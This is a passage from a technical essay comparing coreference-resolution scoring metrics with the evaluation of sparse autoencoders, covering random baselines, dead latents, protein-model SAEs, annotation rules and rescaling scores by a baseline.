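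The running example from Pradhan and colleagues contains such an entity, {c, d}. Deleting it raises MUC from 0.40 to 0.44 but lowers B-cubed from 0.45 to 0.40 and BLANC from 0.37 to 0.33. Mention-based CEAF rises from 0.53 to 0.62 and entity-based CEAF from 0.52 to 0.65, because {c, d} was not matched to any reference entity and only lowered precision.

The credit is partly deserved. OntoNotes leaves singletons out of the key, so a system that includes a key mention has correctly marked the phrase as coreferring with something. That is useful to measure, but it seems better to give mention detection a separate score, as Recasens and Hovy suggest. When one number covers both, a reader can't tell whether a system has improved at finding mentions or at grouping them.

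### LEA: credit only for links

Moosavi and Strube designed LEA, the Link-based Entity-Aware metric, to avoid the effect. It weights the share of links preserved in each key entity by the entity's size:

recall = Σᵢ (|Kᵢ| · Σⱼ link(Kᵢ ∩ Rⱼ)/link(Kᵢ)) / Σᵢ |Kᵢ|

Here link(K) is the number of links in K. Precision uses the same formula with the key and the response swapped. A user can replace size with another measure of importance, such as one that favours entities mentioned by name.

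In the running example, the response preserves one of the three links in K₁ (ab) and one of the six in K₂ (fg). Recall is

(3 × 1/3 + 4 × 1/6) / (3 + 4) = 0.24.

In the other direction, R₁ has one link and it is right, R₂ has one and it is wrong, and R₃ has six, of which one is right. Precision is

(2 × 1 + 2 × 0 + 4 × 1/6) / (2 + 2 + 4) = 0.33,

and F1 is 0.28. Mention d earns nothing for being in the response, because it shares no correct link there. Deleting {c, d} leaves recall unchanged and raises precision to 0.44, so F1 rises to 0.31.

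LEA also gives trivial outputs low scores. When Moosavi and Strube left every detected mention in the CoNLL test set as a singleton, LEA was 0, while B-cubed F1 was 26.20% and entity-based CEAF was 9.08%. When they put all the detected mentions in one entity, LEA recall was 82.31%, but precision was 2.27% and F1 was 4.43%. Three real resolvers scored between 55% and 57%. For Luo's four responses to the twelve-mention text, LEA gives 0.84, 0.70, 0.48 and 0, which is the order Luo wanted.

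However, a response that links nothing gets an LEA of zero only when the key has no singletons, as in OntoNotes. LEA treats a singleton as having one link, from the mention to itself, so when annotators label singletons, a response gets easy credit for leaving those mentions alone. In a text where 60% of the mentions are singletons, a response that linked nothing would get an LEA of 0.60.

Moosavi and Strube acknowledge another weakness. Adding one wrong mention to a correct entity of n mentions costs

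(n + 1)(1 − n(n − 1)/((n + 1)n)) = 2

mentions' worth of precision credit, whether the entity has two mentions or twenty. B-cubed barely does better. Its loss is 2 − 1/(n + 1), or 1.67 for an entity of two and 1.91 for an entity of ten. LEA's advantage with extra mentions is similarly thin. It alone ranks two extra mentions linked to each other as less harmful than one extra mention attached to a correct entity. In the artificial test with 79 key mentions, that difference in precision is 0.9753 against 0.9750.

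### Scores of SAEs with random parts

LEA can exclude credit for the easy part of the task because the key shows which links are right. Nobody has a key to the features that a language model uses, so SAE researchers need to find out what score an SAE can get without learning any of those features.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) introduces three baselines that keep part of an SAE at or near its random starting values. The Frozen Decoder keeps the dictionary vectors at their starting values and trains only the encoder, which determines when each latent is active. The Soft-Frozen Decoder lets the vectors move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. The Frozen Encoder keeps the encoder's weights random and trains the activation thresholds and the dictionary vectors.

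They trained these baselines and ordinary SAEs on the same 500 million tokens. The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, with 73,728 latents, about 160 of them active at a time. The researchers then ran three tests:

- For interpretability, GPT-4o-mini described a latent from its strongest examples. A second copy used the description to predict whether the latent was active on each of 100 texts, half of which activated it. The score is the accuracy.
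- For sparse probing, they chose the latent that best separated texts with and without a concept, such as a profession or a language, and measured how accurately a simple classifier could detect the concept from that latent alone.
- For causal editing, they replaced some of the latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan while the people there still speak French. The score averages success at changing the target attribute and success at preserving the others.

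The best baseline for each test scored 0.87 against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. The table shows the baselines separately for one SAE design, BatchTopK. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the model's activations that the SAE reproduces.

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
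|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

No single baseline comes close to the trained SAE on every measure. Korznikov and colleagues also compared trained and frozen SAEs at another layer of Gemma and in Llama-3-8B, with three training runs each. The trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for sparse probing, 20 of 30 for causal editing and all 30 for explained variance. So the paper's claim that the baselines "match" trained SAEs is too strong, but the gaps are small considering how much of each frozen SAE is random.

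A Frozen Decoder baseline for Llama-3-8B had an explained variance of 0 and a probing accuracy of 0.5, no better than guessing. It still scored 0.485 on causal editing, against 0.527 for the trained SAE, probably because an edit with no effect preserves all the other attributes and so earns about half the marks. This closely resembles the mention identification effect, since the score averages a hard requirement with one that a system can meet by doing nothing.

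### Good reconstruction with few of the features

Korznikov and colleagues also created artificial data with known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each data point from about 20 of them. They trained SAEs with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time, so the SAEs' size and target sparsity matched the data.

When all the features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. In a more realistic version, a few features were common and most were rare. All four designs then explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7% to 9%.

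Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. With the frequencies used in this experiment, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activations, so an SAE can reconstruct much of the data from them. Counting recovered features gives a very rare feature the same weight as a common one, just as entity-based CEAF gives small and large entities the same weight. The same SAEs would score much higher if the count were weighted by frequency. The test still shows that explained variance is poor evidence that an SAE has found most of the features. It is weaker evidence about which SAE design to use, because TopK's advantage did not hold on the real language model.

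### What the frozen baselines can still learn

The baselines are only partly random. In the Frozen Decoder, the encoder has about 170 million trainable weights (73,728 latents times 2,304 dimensions), and it determines which inputs activate a latent.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) shuffled the dictionary vectors of a published SAE for Gemma-2-2B, so that each latent had another latent's vector. The score for sparse probing with five latents fell only from 0.858 to 0.857, and the interpretability score stayed at 0.790, because both tests depend only on when latents are active, not on the dictionary vectors. The causal editing score, which does depend on the vectors, fell from 0.697 to 0.290. Freezing the decoder is therefore a weak control for probing and interpretability, because the encoder, which determines when latents are active, can still learn.

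The Frozen Encoder is a harder control for them, and it does worse. Its probing accuracy is 0.638, and only about 30% of its latents in the BatchTopK design had an interpretability score above 0.7. Chanin also tested an SAE with entirely random weights and a threshold set to match the published SAE's number of active latents. It scored 0.744 for sparse probing, 0.694 for interpretability and 0.291 for causal editing, all well below the published SAE. Chanin says the audit complements the work of Korznikov and colleagues, and warns that someone could mistake a random SAE with a probing score of 0.744 for a weak but meaningful one.

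Korznikov and colleagues calculate that, in the Soft-Frozen Decoder, the chance of a given feature lying within the permitted range of any starting vector is below 10⁻³¹⁵. That rules out an exact match with an arbitrary feature, but not a partial one. A unit vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a cosine of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that starting direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random vectors in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a latent can turn a long way towards a feature. If four latents with unrelated starting directions all turn this far towards the same feature, the sum of their vectors has a cosine of 0.83 with it.

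A stricter limit leaves a vector less room to move toward a feature. With a limit of 0.9, a vector can reach a cosine of 0.44 with a feature perpendicular to its starting direction, and with 0.95 only 0.31. When Korznikov and colleagues tightened the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, explained variance fell from 0.785 to 0.691, but probing fell only from 0.659 to 0.637 and causal editing from 0.728 to 0.681. With the vectors frozen from the same kind of random start, probing was 0.669 and causal editing 0.562. Letting the vectors move evidently improves causal editing but not probing, and most of the improvement comes from the first small movement.

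The baselines show that high scores don't require dictionary vectors that point along the model's features, but this doesn't mean that SAEs learn nothing. Korznikov and colleagues call their findings a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs.

A test can also have a baseline of zero. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained SAEs on the same layer of an image model from different random starts and paired their latents by the direction of their vectors. Li then removed the two latents in a pair separately and compared how each removal changed the model's output. Depending on the model and layer, 12% to 70% of the pairs had nearly the same effect. None did when the second SAE had frozen random vectors. That zero was close to inevitable, because two removals can agree this closely at the edited layer only if the vectors have a cosine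 of at least 0.87, which random vectors in so many dimensions almost never reach. The result is good evidence that some latents recur across training runs, though recurrence alone doesn't make them the model's own features.

### Ordinary SAEs on random transformers

Another way to prevent an SAE from finding learned features is to give it a model that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of those models with random weights. For some versions, they replaced each weight matrix with noise of the same mean and variance. For others, they used the original models before training. As a control, they fed the trained model noise in place of its word vectors, so that a word no longer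 had a consistent representation.

A language model then wrote explanations for 100 latents from each SAE and used each explanation to judge which marked words activated that latent. For the model with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. Trained and random scores were further apart in the smallest models. Earlier research had also found clear differences between trained and random versions of single-layer models and of models of chess games.

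The overlap occurs because a random transformer still gives each word a consistent vector, so an SAE can learn a latent for a single word. The random models had latents for "trainers", "small" and "tasks", for example. These are easy to describe, and a description such as "the word 'tasks'" predicts the latent's activity well. As with finding mentions, the score gives credit for something real that requires little of what researchers want to measure. *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a forum thread, relays a similar response from interpretability researchers, including Adam Karvonen and Sam Marks, who considered the results valid but partly a product of how the explanations were generated and scored.

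Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different words. The spread grew in later layers of the trained models but stayed low in the random ones. Only the trained models had latents that responded to many different words and still matched their explanations well, so their SAEs had captured something that the average score did not reflect.

### Rescaling a score by its baseline

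One way to remove easy credit is to subtract the score of a baseline, as Klotz and colleagues do with untrained SAEs. But the largest possible difference then depends on the baseline. An SAE can beat a baseline of 0.69 by at most 0.31, and a baseline of 0.29 by 0.71. Rescaling corrects for this:

corrected score = (score − baseline) / (maximum − baseline)

The rescaled score is 0 for the baseline and 1 for perfect performance. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) uses the same rescaling to compare tests with different chances of guessing correctly, such as 1/2 for a yes-or-no question and 1/5 for a question with five options.

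The adjusted Rand index applies it to groupings. In the summit text from Recasens Potau's thesis, four of the 91 pairs of mentions corefer, and the system links five pairs and agrees with the key on 86. For the baseline, imagine shuffling the mentions among the system's groups without changing the group sizes. The shuffled response would share 4 × 5/91 = 0.22 links with the key on average, and would agree with it on 91 − 4 − 5 + 2 × 0.22 = 82.44 pairs. The adjusted index is

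(86 − 82.44) / (91 − 82.44) = 0.42.

A response that links nothing agrees on 87 pairs, but so does every shuffled version of it, so its adjusted index is 0.

The arithmetic is the same for SAEs, but researchers have to choose the baseline. *SAE-Audit* (2026), which compares latents with named attributes of clinical trials, reports a mean F1 of 0.399 for its SAE, 0.221 for random directions and 0.137 for neurons. The table rescales that result and some of the earlier ones.

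| Test | Trained SAE | Baseline | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.721 | 0.500 (guessing) | 0.44 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.721 | 0.638 (Frozen Encoder) | 0.23 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.721 | 0.692 (Frozen Decoder) | 0.09 |
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.744 (all weights random) | 0.45 |
| Interpretability | 0.790 | 0.694 (all weights random) | 0.31 |
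| Causal editing | 0.697 | 0.291 (all weights random) | 0.57 |
| F1 for trial attributes | 0.399 | 0.221 (random directions) | 0.23 |

The top three rows describe the same SAE, and its corrected score ranges from 0.44 to 0.09 depending on the baseline. The lowest score understates what the SAE has learned, because the Frozen Decoder has a trained encoder and the correction subtracts what that encoder learned. Correcting only for guessing overstates it, since even a random dictionary with tens of thousands of latents will contain some that happen to fit a concept. For probing, the Frozen Encoder seems the fairest of the three. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three of their baselines alongside any new SAE design and reading the gap on each test separately.

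Rescaling doesn't help if the score hardly responds to the hard part of the task. For the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, subtracting the random transformer's average would leave almost nothing, even though the trained model's SAEs had a kind of latent that the random model's SAEs lacked. Similarly, in coreference, subtracting a fixed baseline from B-cubed would lower both outputs' scores, but the output with 1,350 wrong pairs would still score higher than the original.

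## Items found on one side only and rules left unstated

B-cubed compares the entity containing a mention in the answer key with the entity containing it in the system's output, but a mention that the system misses or invents appears in only one of the two. Bagga and Baldwin gave no rule for such cases and published no program that would have shown one. By 2010 other researchers had at least five rules, some of which ranked real systems in opposite orders. Researchers who score latents face similar choices and have also made them differently.

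### Rules for unmatched mentions

In 2009, Stoyanov, Gilbert and colleagues, in *Conundrums in Noun Phrase Coreference Resolution*, called a mention "twinless" if it appears in only the key or only the response. Bengtson and Roth had left such mentions out of the score the year before. Stoyanov and colleagues thought this too lenient, because a system could do well by extracting only the mentions it was surest of. They proposed two variants of B-cubed:

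- B³₀ deletes spurious mentions from the response and gives each missed mention a recall of zero.
- B³all keeps spurious mentions and gives each one a precision of 1/|R|, where |R| is the size of its response entity. A missed mention gets a recall of 1/|K|, where |K| is the size of its key entity.

Rahman and Ng, also in 2009, deleted spurious mentions only if the system had left them as singletons. In *Evaluation Metrics For End-to-End Coreference Resolution Systems*, Cai and Strube (2010) assume that Rahman and Ng then applied something like B³all. Cai and Strube's own rule also deletes spurious singletons, but it adds every missed mention to the response as a singleton. To calculate precision, it also adds the remaining spurious mentions to the key as singletons.

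Suppose the key is {a, b, c} and the response is {a, b, d}, so the system has missed c and added d, which is not in the key. The table shows B-cubed precision for this response alone and with one extra singleton, either {c}, whose item is in the key, or {e}, whose item is not.

| Rule | {a, b, d} | With {c} added | With {e} added |
|---|---|---|---|
| B³₀ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B³all | 0.556 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
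| Rahman and Ng | 0.556 | 0.667 | 0.556 |
| Cai and Strube | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Original formula | 0.444 | 0.583 (published as 0.333) | 0.333 |

B³₀ gives perfect precision to a response that wrongly links d to two other mentions. B³all rises when the system adds a singleton, even a spurious one. Pradhan and colleagues use this example to argue for the original formula, which gives a spurious mention no credit. They report that adding {c} lowers the original formula's precision from 0.444 to 0.333.

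That figure doesn't follow from their formula. Mention c is in the key, so the singleton {c} has a precision of 1, and the average is (2/3 + 2/3 + 0 + 1)/4 = 0.583. The published 0.333 is correct for {e}. Their argument therefore holds for invented mentions, which raise B³all and lower the original score. But adding {c} raises the original score more than it raises B³all, which is another instance of the mention identification effect.

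Cai and Strube wanted a score that would not change with the number of singletons a mention finder produced. They achieved that here, but their rule also gives credit for mentions the system never found. If a system returns nothing for the key {a, b, c}, the rule turns the empty response into {a}, {b} and {c}, which gives a precision of 1, a recall of 1/3 and an F1 of 0.50.

The choice of rule also changed which version of a real system scored higher. Cai and Strube ran one resolver with two mention finders. The first proposed 8,387 mentions, about half of them in the key, and the second proposed 4,956, of which 85% were in the key. The second version scored higher under Cai and Strube's rule, with an F1 of 73.9% against 70.8%. The first scored higher under B³₀, by 70.1% to 68.4%, and the two were almost equal under B³all. Stoyanov and colleagues had shown that these differences come only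 from unmatched mentions. On one collection, their resolver scored 70.9% under B³all and 68.4% under B³₀, but when they supplied the annotated mentions, it scored 76.1% under both.

CEAF caused a similar dispute. Stoyanov and colleagues left it out of their study because invented mentions made its precision so low. Cai and Strube objected that mention-based CEAF gives the same score whether a system leaves two invented mentions unlinked or wrongly links them. The original B-cubed formula does the same, since an invented mention scores zero either way.

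### The CoNLL scorer

The organisers of the 2011 and 2012 CoNLL contests adopted Cai and Strube's rule, but the contests' scoring program had a bug, which Recasens and colleagues identified in 2013. The program also calculated BLANC for mentions that systems had found themselves, although nobody had yet defined BLANC for that case. According to CoNLL's *Reference Implementation of Coreference Scoring Algorithms*, the debugging revealed problems other than bugs, and a committee of experts then agreed on a standard. The committee consulted Baldwin, and Pradhan and colleagues concluded that B-cubed and CEAF had always been able to handle unmatched mentions.

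The new program therefore applies the original formulas, with the extended definition of BLANC, and moves no mentions between the key and the response. Pradhan and colleagues used it to rescore all the contest systems. B-cubed scores fell considerably, and so did the contest averages, which include them. The systems stayed in largely the same order, though some lower-ranked ones moved by one or two places, and the official rankings were left unchanged. The order may have been stable partly because B-cubed was only one of three metrics in the average.

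Pradhan and colleagues attribute the fall in B-cubed scores to the singletons that the old rule added and to B-cubed's repeated use of the same entity. The new scores also involve this repeated use, so it can't explain the change by itself. The added singletons are the more likely cause, perhaps together with the bug, whose effect Pradhan and colleagues don't report separately. In any case, B-cubed scores from the old and new programs aren't comparable, even for the same system and texts.

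The reference scorer gave researchers one rule, a set of test cases and a worked example with unmatched mentions. It also kept some debatable choices. According to its CoNLL notes, a response mention must match a key mention exactly, so a system that marks "38-year-old" where the key has "the 38-year-old" is counted as missing one mention and adding a spurious one. The scorer reports a separate score for finding mentions, but on OntoNotes, which has no singletons, that score still depends partly on how the system groups mentions.

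### Latents that are never active

An SAE and a list of concepts can also fail to match. Some latents are never active, some are active but match no concept on the list, and some concepts have no latent. The comparison with unmatched mentions is an inference, but in both cases a scorer has to decide whether to include each unmatched item in the denominator.

A latent is dead if no input activates it. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with identical settings on many models. Almost no latents were dead for the language model GPT-2, but 72% were dead for AlphaFold3, which predicts protein shapes. For ESM3, another protein model, the share ranged from 20% to 80% depending on the layer.

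Simon and colleagues trace most of this to the average activation of the model, μ. At the start of training, a latent with encoder weights w computes

w·x = w·μ + w·(x − μ)

and is active only if the result is above zero. The first term is the same for every input. Suppose one position in x is always close to 1,000 while the others vary by about 1. A weight of −0.01 on that position contributes −10 every time, and the rest of the input can't make up for it. A weight of +0.01 makes the latent positive on every input. Subtracting μ from the activations before training reduced the share of latents that were dead at the start from 98% to under 5% for AlphaFold3. The number of dead latents can thus depend heavily on how researchers prepared the activations, and it reveals little about whether the live latents match concepts.

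It also depends on the number of test inputs. For an untrained SAE, Simon and colleagues estimate the share of latents that stay below zero on all N inputs as

Φ(−C/γ), with C = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N).

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and γ is the size of μ relative to the variation around it. If γ is 3, about 15% of latents appear dead on 1,000 inputs, but only 8% on 100,000.

Counting or excluding dead latents can change which SAE scores higher. Suppose two SAEs each have 10,000 latents. In the first, 7,200 are dead and 560 of the live ones match a concept. In the second, none are dead and 1,000 match. The second SAE has the higher share of matches among all latents (10% to 5.6%), but the first has the higher share among live latents (20% to 10%).

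Recent papers on protein models usually count live latents. *RumiFold* (2026) reports that 13.7% of the live latents in one of its SAEs qualify for a label, compared with 1.1% for an untrained dictionary. *Structure, Not Sequence* (2026) reports labels for 5,595 live latents from dictionaries at five points in a folding model. Each dictionary has 8,192 entries, so these latents make up 14% of all 40,960 entries.

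Counting only live latents seems right for precision, because a dead latent doesn't activate on any input, much as a coreference system makes no prediction about a phrase that it doesn't extract. The wasted capacity should still be measured, most naturally in recall, because a concept that a dead latent might have represented may remain unmatched. *RumiFold* reports this coverage separately, as the number of annotated concepts that have a latent of their own.

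A latent can also be live but redundant. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) counts dead and duplicated dictionary items separately. In one comparison on a small language model, an SAE design called MP-SAE had no dead items, so counting only those would have revealed no problem. But it had 874 duplicates, and only 72% of its dictionary was usable.

### Latents without a concept

Protein models are a useful test case because biologists have annotated many proteins in detail. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and each position in the chain is called a residue. Swiss-Prot, a database that experts maintain by hand, marks which residues belong to binding sites, domains and other structures. A domain is a stretch of the chain, often hundreds of residues long, that has its own structure or function.

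Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, trained SAEs on a small version of ESM-2, a model that treats amino acids much as a language model treats words. Each layer had 320 neurons, and each SAE had 10,240 latents. Simon and Zou compared neurons and latents with 433 Swiss-Prot concepts and counted a match when F1 was above 0.5 on both halves of their data. These are their best results for a layer, with the shares calculated from them:

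| Quantity | Neurons | SAE latents | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units that match a concept | 46 | 2,548 | 55 |
| Share of all units | 14% | 25% | 1.7 |
| Concepts with a match | 15 | 143 | 9.5 |
| Share of the 433 concepts | 3.5% | 33% | 9.5 |

The SAE does better on every count, but its advantage ranges from 1.7-fold to 55-fold. *InterPLM* emphasizes the first row, where the SAE benefits from having 32 times as many units. The number of concepts better measures how much known biology the units cover, although a larger dictionary also has more chances to match each concept.

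Even in the best layer, about three quarters of the latents match no concept, but not all of these should be counted as failures. One latent is active on a specific amino acid in a short pattern called a Nudix box. It was also strongly active on a protein for which Swiss-Prot lists no Nudix box, which counts as a false positive. But another database, InterPro, records one in that protein. Swiss-Prot's annotations were incomplete in this case, as OntoNotes's are when a system extracts a genuine singleton.

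Simon and Zou also had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, describe 1,200 latents and predict from each description how strongly the latent would respond to other proteins. The median correlation between predicted and real values was 0.72. The accuracy of a description was almost uncorrelated with how well the latent matched a Swiss-Prot concept (r = 0.11). Evidently, many latents that match no Swiss-Prot concept still respond to something describable.

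A scorer could accept a written description as a label, but then every latent may get one. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) uses an SAE with 16,384 latents, each with a description written by GPT-5. The share of labelled latents is 100% by construction, so it no longer works as a score. Only a test of the descriptions, such as the one in *InterPLM*, can separate good labels from bad ones.

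### Counting residues or domains

Simon and Zou found that ordinary recall penalised latents for being more specific than the annotations. One latent is active on two fixed positions in tyrosine recombinase domains. It is active only in these domains, so its precision is 1. But the domains are so long that it covers only 1.1% of their residues, which gives it a recall of 0.011 and an F1 of 0.02.

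*InterPLM* keeps precision per residue but calculates recall per domain:

recall = domains with at least one correctly active residue / all domains

The latent is active in all 45 of the test domains, so its recall rises from 0.011 to 1.0 and its F1 from 0.02 to 1.0. Only the denominator of recall has changed. The new score is much closer to a biologist's judgement of a latent that reliably recognises tyrosine recombinases, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know where each domain begins and ends.

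Counting recall per domain but precision per residue still penalises the specific latents that per-domain recall was meant to help. Suppose there are 45 domains of 200 residues each. One latent is active on every residue in them, and another on two residues in each. Both are also wrongly active on one residue in each of 200 other proteins. The two latents detect the same domains and have the same false positives, and both have a recall of 1. But the first has a precision of 9,000/9,200, or 0.98, and an F1 score of 0.99, while the second has a precision of 90/290, or 0.31, and an F1 score of 0.47, so only the first counts as a match. If precision were also counted per region, with each of the 200 other proteins as one region, both would have a precision of 45/245, or 0.18.

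Later papers refer to this method but don't always use the same rule. Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, do count recall per domain. Liu, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *ProtSAE*, cite Simon and Zou for their F1 score but give the ordinary recall formula, true positives divided by the sum of true positives and false negatives. If that formula were applied residue by residue, the tyrosine recombinase latent would again score 0.02.

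Parsan and colleagues' results also show why it matters whether one counts concepts or latent-concept pairs. They trained two SAE designs on a small and a large version of ESM-2 and compared them with 476 concepts.

| Model and SAE design | Concepts matched | Latent–concept pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Small, Matryoshka | 72 | 287 |
| Small, TopK | 95 | 844 |
| Large, Matryoshka | 233 | 2,677 |
| Large, TopK | 233 | 2,461 |

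On the small model, TopK matches about a third more concepts than Matryoshka but has almost three times as many pairs. It has nearly nine pairs for each concept it matches, while Matryoshka has four. Counting pairs raises an SAE's score when many of its latents match the same concept, whereas CEAF would penalise all but one of those latents.

Averaging over concepts has its own bias, because it gives every concept on the list the same weight. For the Matryoshka SAE on the large model, 193 of the 233 matched concepts are types of domain. It matches 75% of the domain concepts and 18% of the others, so the overall figure of 49% depends on the proportion of domain concepts on the list. Averaging over residues would instead give more weight to concepts that cover many residues. Suppose one concept covers 9,000 residues with a recall of 0.9, and another covers 100 with a recall of 0.1. Recall is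 0.50 averaged over concepts and 0.89 averaged over residues.

### The activation threshold

The papers on protein SAEs also differ in when they count a latent as active. Simon and Zou divide each latent's activations by the highest value it reaches on 50,000 proteins. For each latent and concept, they then try five thresholds (0, 0.15, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8) and keep the one with the best F1. Liu and colleagues choose from eight thresholds, most of them at 0.25 or below.

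The activation threshold can decide whether a latent counts as a match for a concept. Suppose a concept covers 100 residues. At a threshold of zero, a latent is active on 90 of them and on 310 others, so its F1 is 2 × 90/(400 + 100) = 0.36, which is below the 0.5 cut-off for a match. At a threshold of half its maximum activation, it is active on 60 of them and on 20 others, so its F1 is 2 × 60/(80 + 100) = 0.67, which is above the cut-off.

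Choosing the best threshold for each pair is reasonable if faint activations are mostly noise, but it gives every latent several chances to match by luck. Simon and Zou limit this problem by requiring a match on a second set of 25,000 proteins. Their scaling also depends on the sample, because one extreme activation lowers all of a latent's other scaled values. If a latent usually reaches 1 but once reaches 10, its usual value is scaled to 0.1, which counts as active only at the threshold of zero.

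### What SAEBench fixes

For SAEs on language models, the nearest equivalent to the CoNLL scorer is a shared set of eight tests that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, published with their code. They also trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on the same data in the same order. *SAEBench* specifies many details that papers might otherwise leave out:

- All tests ignore the special tokens that mark the beginning, end and padding of a text, because some SAEs never saw these in training.
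- The interpretability test samples 1,000 latents that are not dead and gives a language model 14 passages for each.
- Sparse probing uses 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets, with 4,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples for each task.
- The absorption test uses the first letters of words, and averages over the test inputs whose first letter a separate classifier can identify from the model's activations.

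These rules make results from different laboratories comparable, but they also determine what the scores leave out. Dead latents can't lower the interpretability score, so an SAE with 90% dead latents could score as well as one with none. Ten of the 14 passages are random, so if none of those activates the latent, a judge that always answers "inactive" is right 71% of the time. In the absorption test, letters that begin many words count for more than letters that begin few.

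The larger gap concerns latents that match no concept on the list. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that tests with labelled concepts cover only a fraction of each SAE's latents. With one latent per task, sparse probing covers at most 35 latents, and their largest SAEs have about 65,000. The rest of the dictionary could be duplicates or uninterpretable latents without changing the probing score. The interpretability test samples from the whole live dictionary, but it has no list of concepts, so it can't show which ones are missing.

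## Where the reference answer and the test sample come from

Shared programs such as the CoNLL scorer standardize how to compare a response with a key, but people still have to write the key and choose the texts. In coreference, how they do either can change a score by more than the difference between two good systems.

### What annotators mark

Many early coreference collections came from two evaluation programmes, the Message Understanding Conferences (MUC) and Automatic Content Extraction (ACE). Stoyanov and colleagues list the differences between the two programmes' annotation rules.

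| | MUC | ACE |
|---|---|---|
| Relative pronouns, such as "who" | Not marked | Marked |
| Gerunds | Not marked | Marked |
| Nouns inside a longer phrase ("union" in "union members") | Marked | Not marked |
| Names inside a longer phrase | Not marked ("America" in "Bank of America") | Marked only for places ("Russian" in "Russian politicians") |
| Kinds of thing | Any | Seven, including people, organisations and vehicles |
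| Singletons | Not marked | Marked |

The news item about Victoria Chen has nine mentions by Jurafsky and Martin's count. By ACE's rules it has eight, because pay isn't one of the seven kinds of thing ACE marks. By MUC's rules it has seven, because MUC, like OntoNotes, leaves out singletons, and the item has two. If the system's mentions follow the same rules as the key, its B-cubed F1 is 0.77 with nine mentions, 0.74 with eight and 0.70 with seven, even though the system groups the phrases the same way each time.

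Coreference evaluations also differ in whether the system has to find the mentions itself. Around 2004, one group published an F1 of 91.5% for a system that was given perfect information about several parts of the task, and another published 71.3% for a system that did everything automatically. Nobody could tell from these figures which method was better, so Stoyanov and colleagues ran one resolver both ways on six collections. The B-cubed scores here use their B³₀ variant.

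| Collection | MUC F1, own mentions | MUC F1, annotated mentions | B-cubed F1, own mentions | B-cubed F1, annotated mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUC-6 | 68.5 | 85.8 | 68.4 | 76.1 |
| MUC-7 | 62.8 | 81.1 | 64.6 | 75.9 |
| ACE-2 | 66.0 | 76.4 | 76.6 | 78.7 |
| ACE 2003 | 67.9 | 79.7 | 77.9 | 80.6 |
| ACE 2004 | 62.0 | 76.2 | 75.4 | 77.8 |
| ACE 2005 | 67.4 | 79.4 | 72.5 | 76.5 |

Using annotated mentions adds 10 to 18 points to the MUC score. They help most on the MUC collections, where every annotated mention corefers with another, so the list of mentions already contains part of the answer. On the ACE collections, restricting the resolver to mentions that were not singletons raised the MUC score by a further 3 to 10 points. B-cubed fell on three of the four ACE collections, probably because this restriction removed the easy singletons.

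Sparse probing helps an SAE in a similar way, because the researcher uses the concept labels to choose which latent to score. The SAE can score well if one of its tens of thousands of latents is useful, and nobody has to find that latent without the labels.

Scoring against human labels also assumes that the model represents each human concept as a unit. Chanin's example is the letter L, for which a model might have one feature for the capital and another for the lower-case letter. A latent that tracked either feature perfectly would have mediocre recall for "is the letter L". We can therefore conclude little about a latent from a low score, but a high score is good evidence that, on the inputs tested, it tracks the concept or something that nearly always accompanies it.

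### Keys that start from the response

Writing a key from scratch takes a lot of work, so people often start with a system's output and correct it. Binette, York and colleagues did this in *Estimating the Performance of Entity Resolution Algorithms* (2022) for PatentsView, a public database that groups US patents by inventor. They sampled 100 inventors, and two staff members worked through the same inventors independently. Each started with the patents the PatentsView program had already grouped together, removed any that were wrong and searched for any missing. If they found no error, they accepted the program's group.

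Binette and colleagues expected to miss some errors this way, and warn that the resulting scores may be slightly too high. Having two annotators doesn't fully solve this, because people who start from the same draft are likely to overlook the same mistakes. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence that they are right than it would be if each had worked without a draft.

Descriptions written by a language model depend much more on the response, because the model writes them to fit the latent's own active texts. A high score on other texts shows that someone could describe roughly when the latent is active. A low score can mean that the latent has no simple pattern, that the model described it badly, or that the judging model made mistakes.

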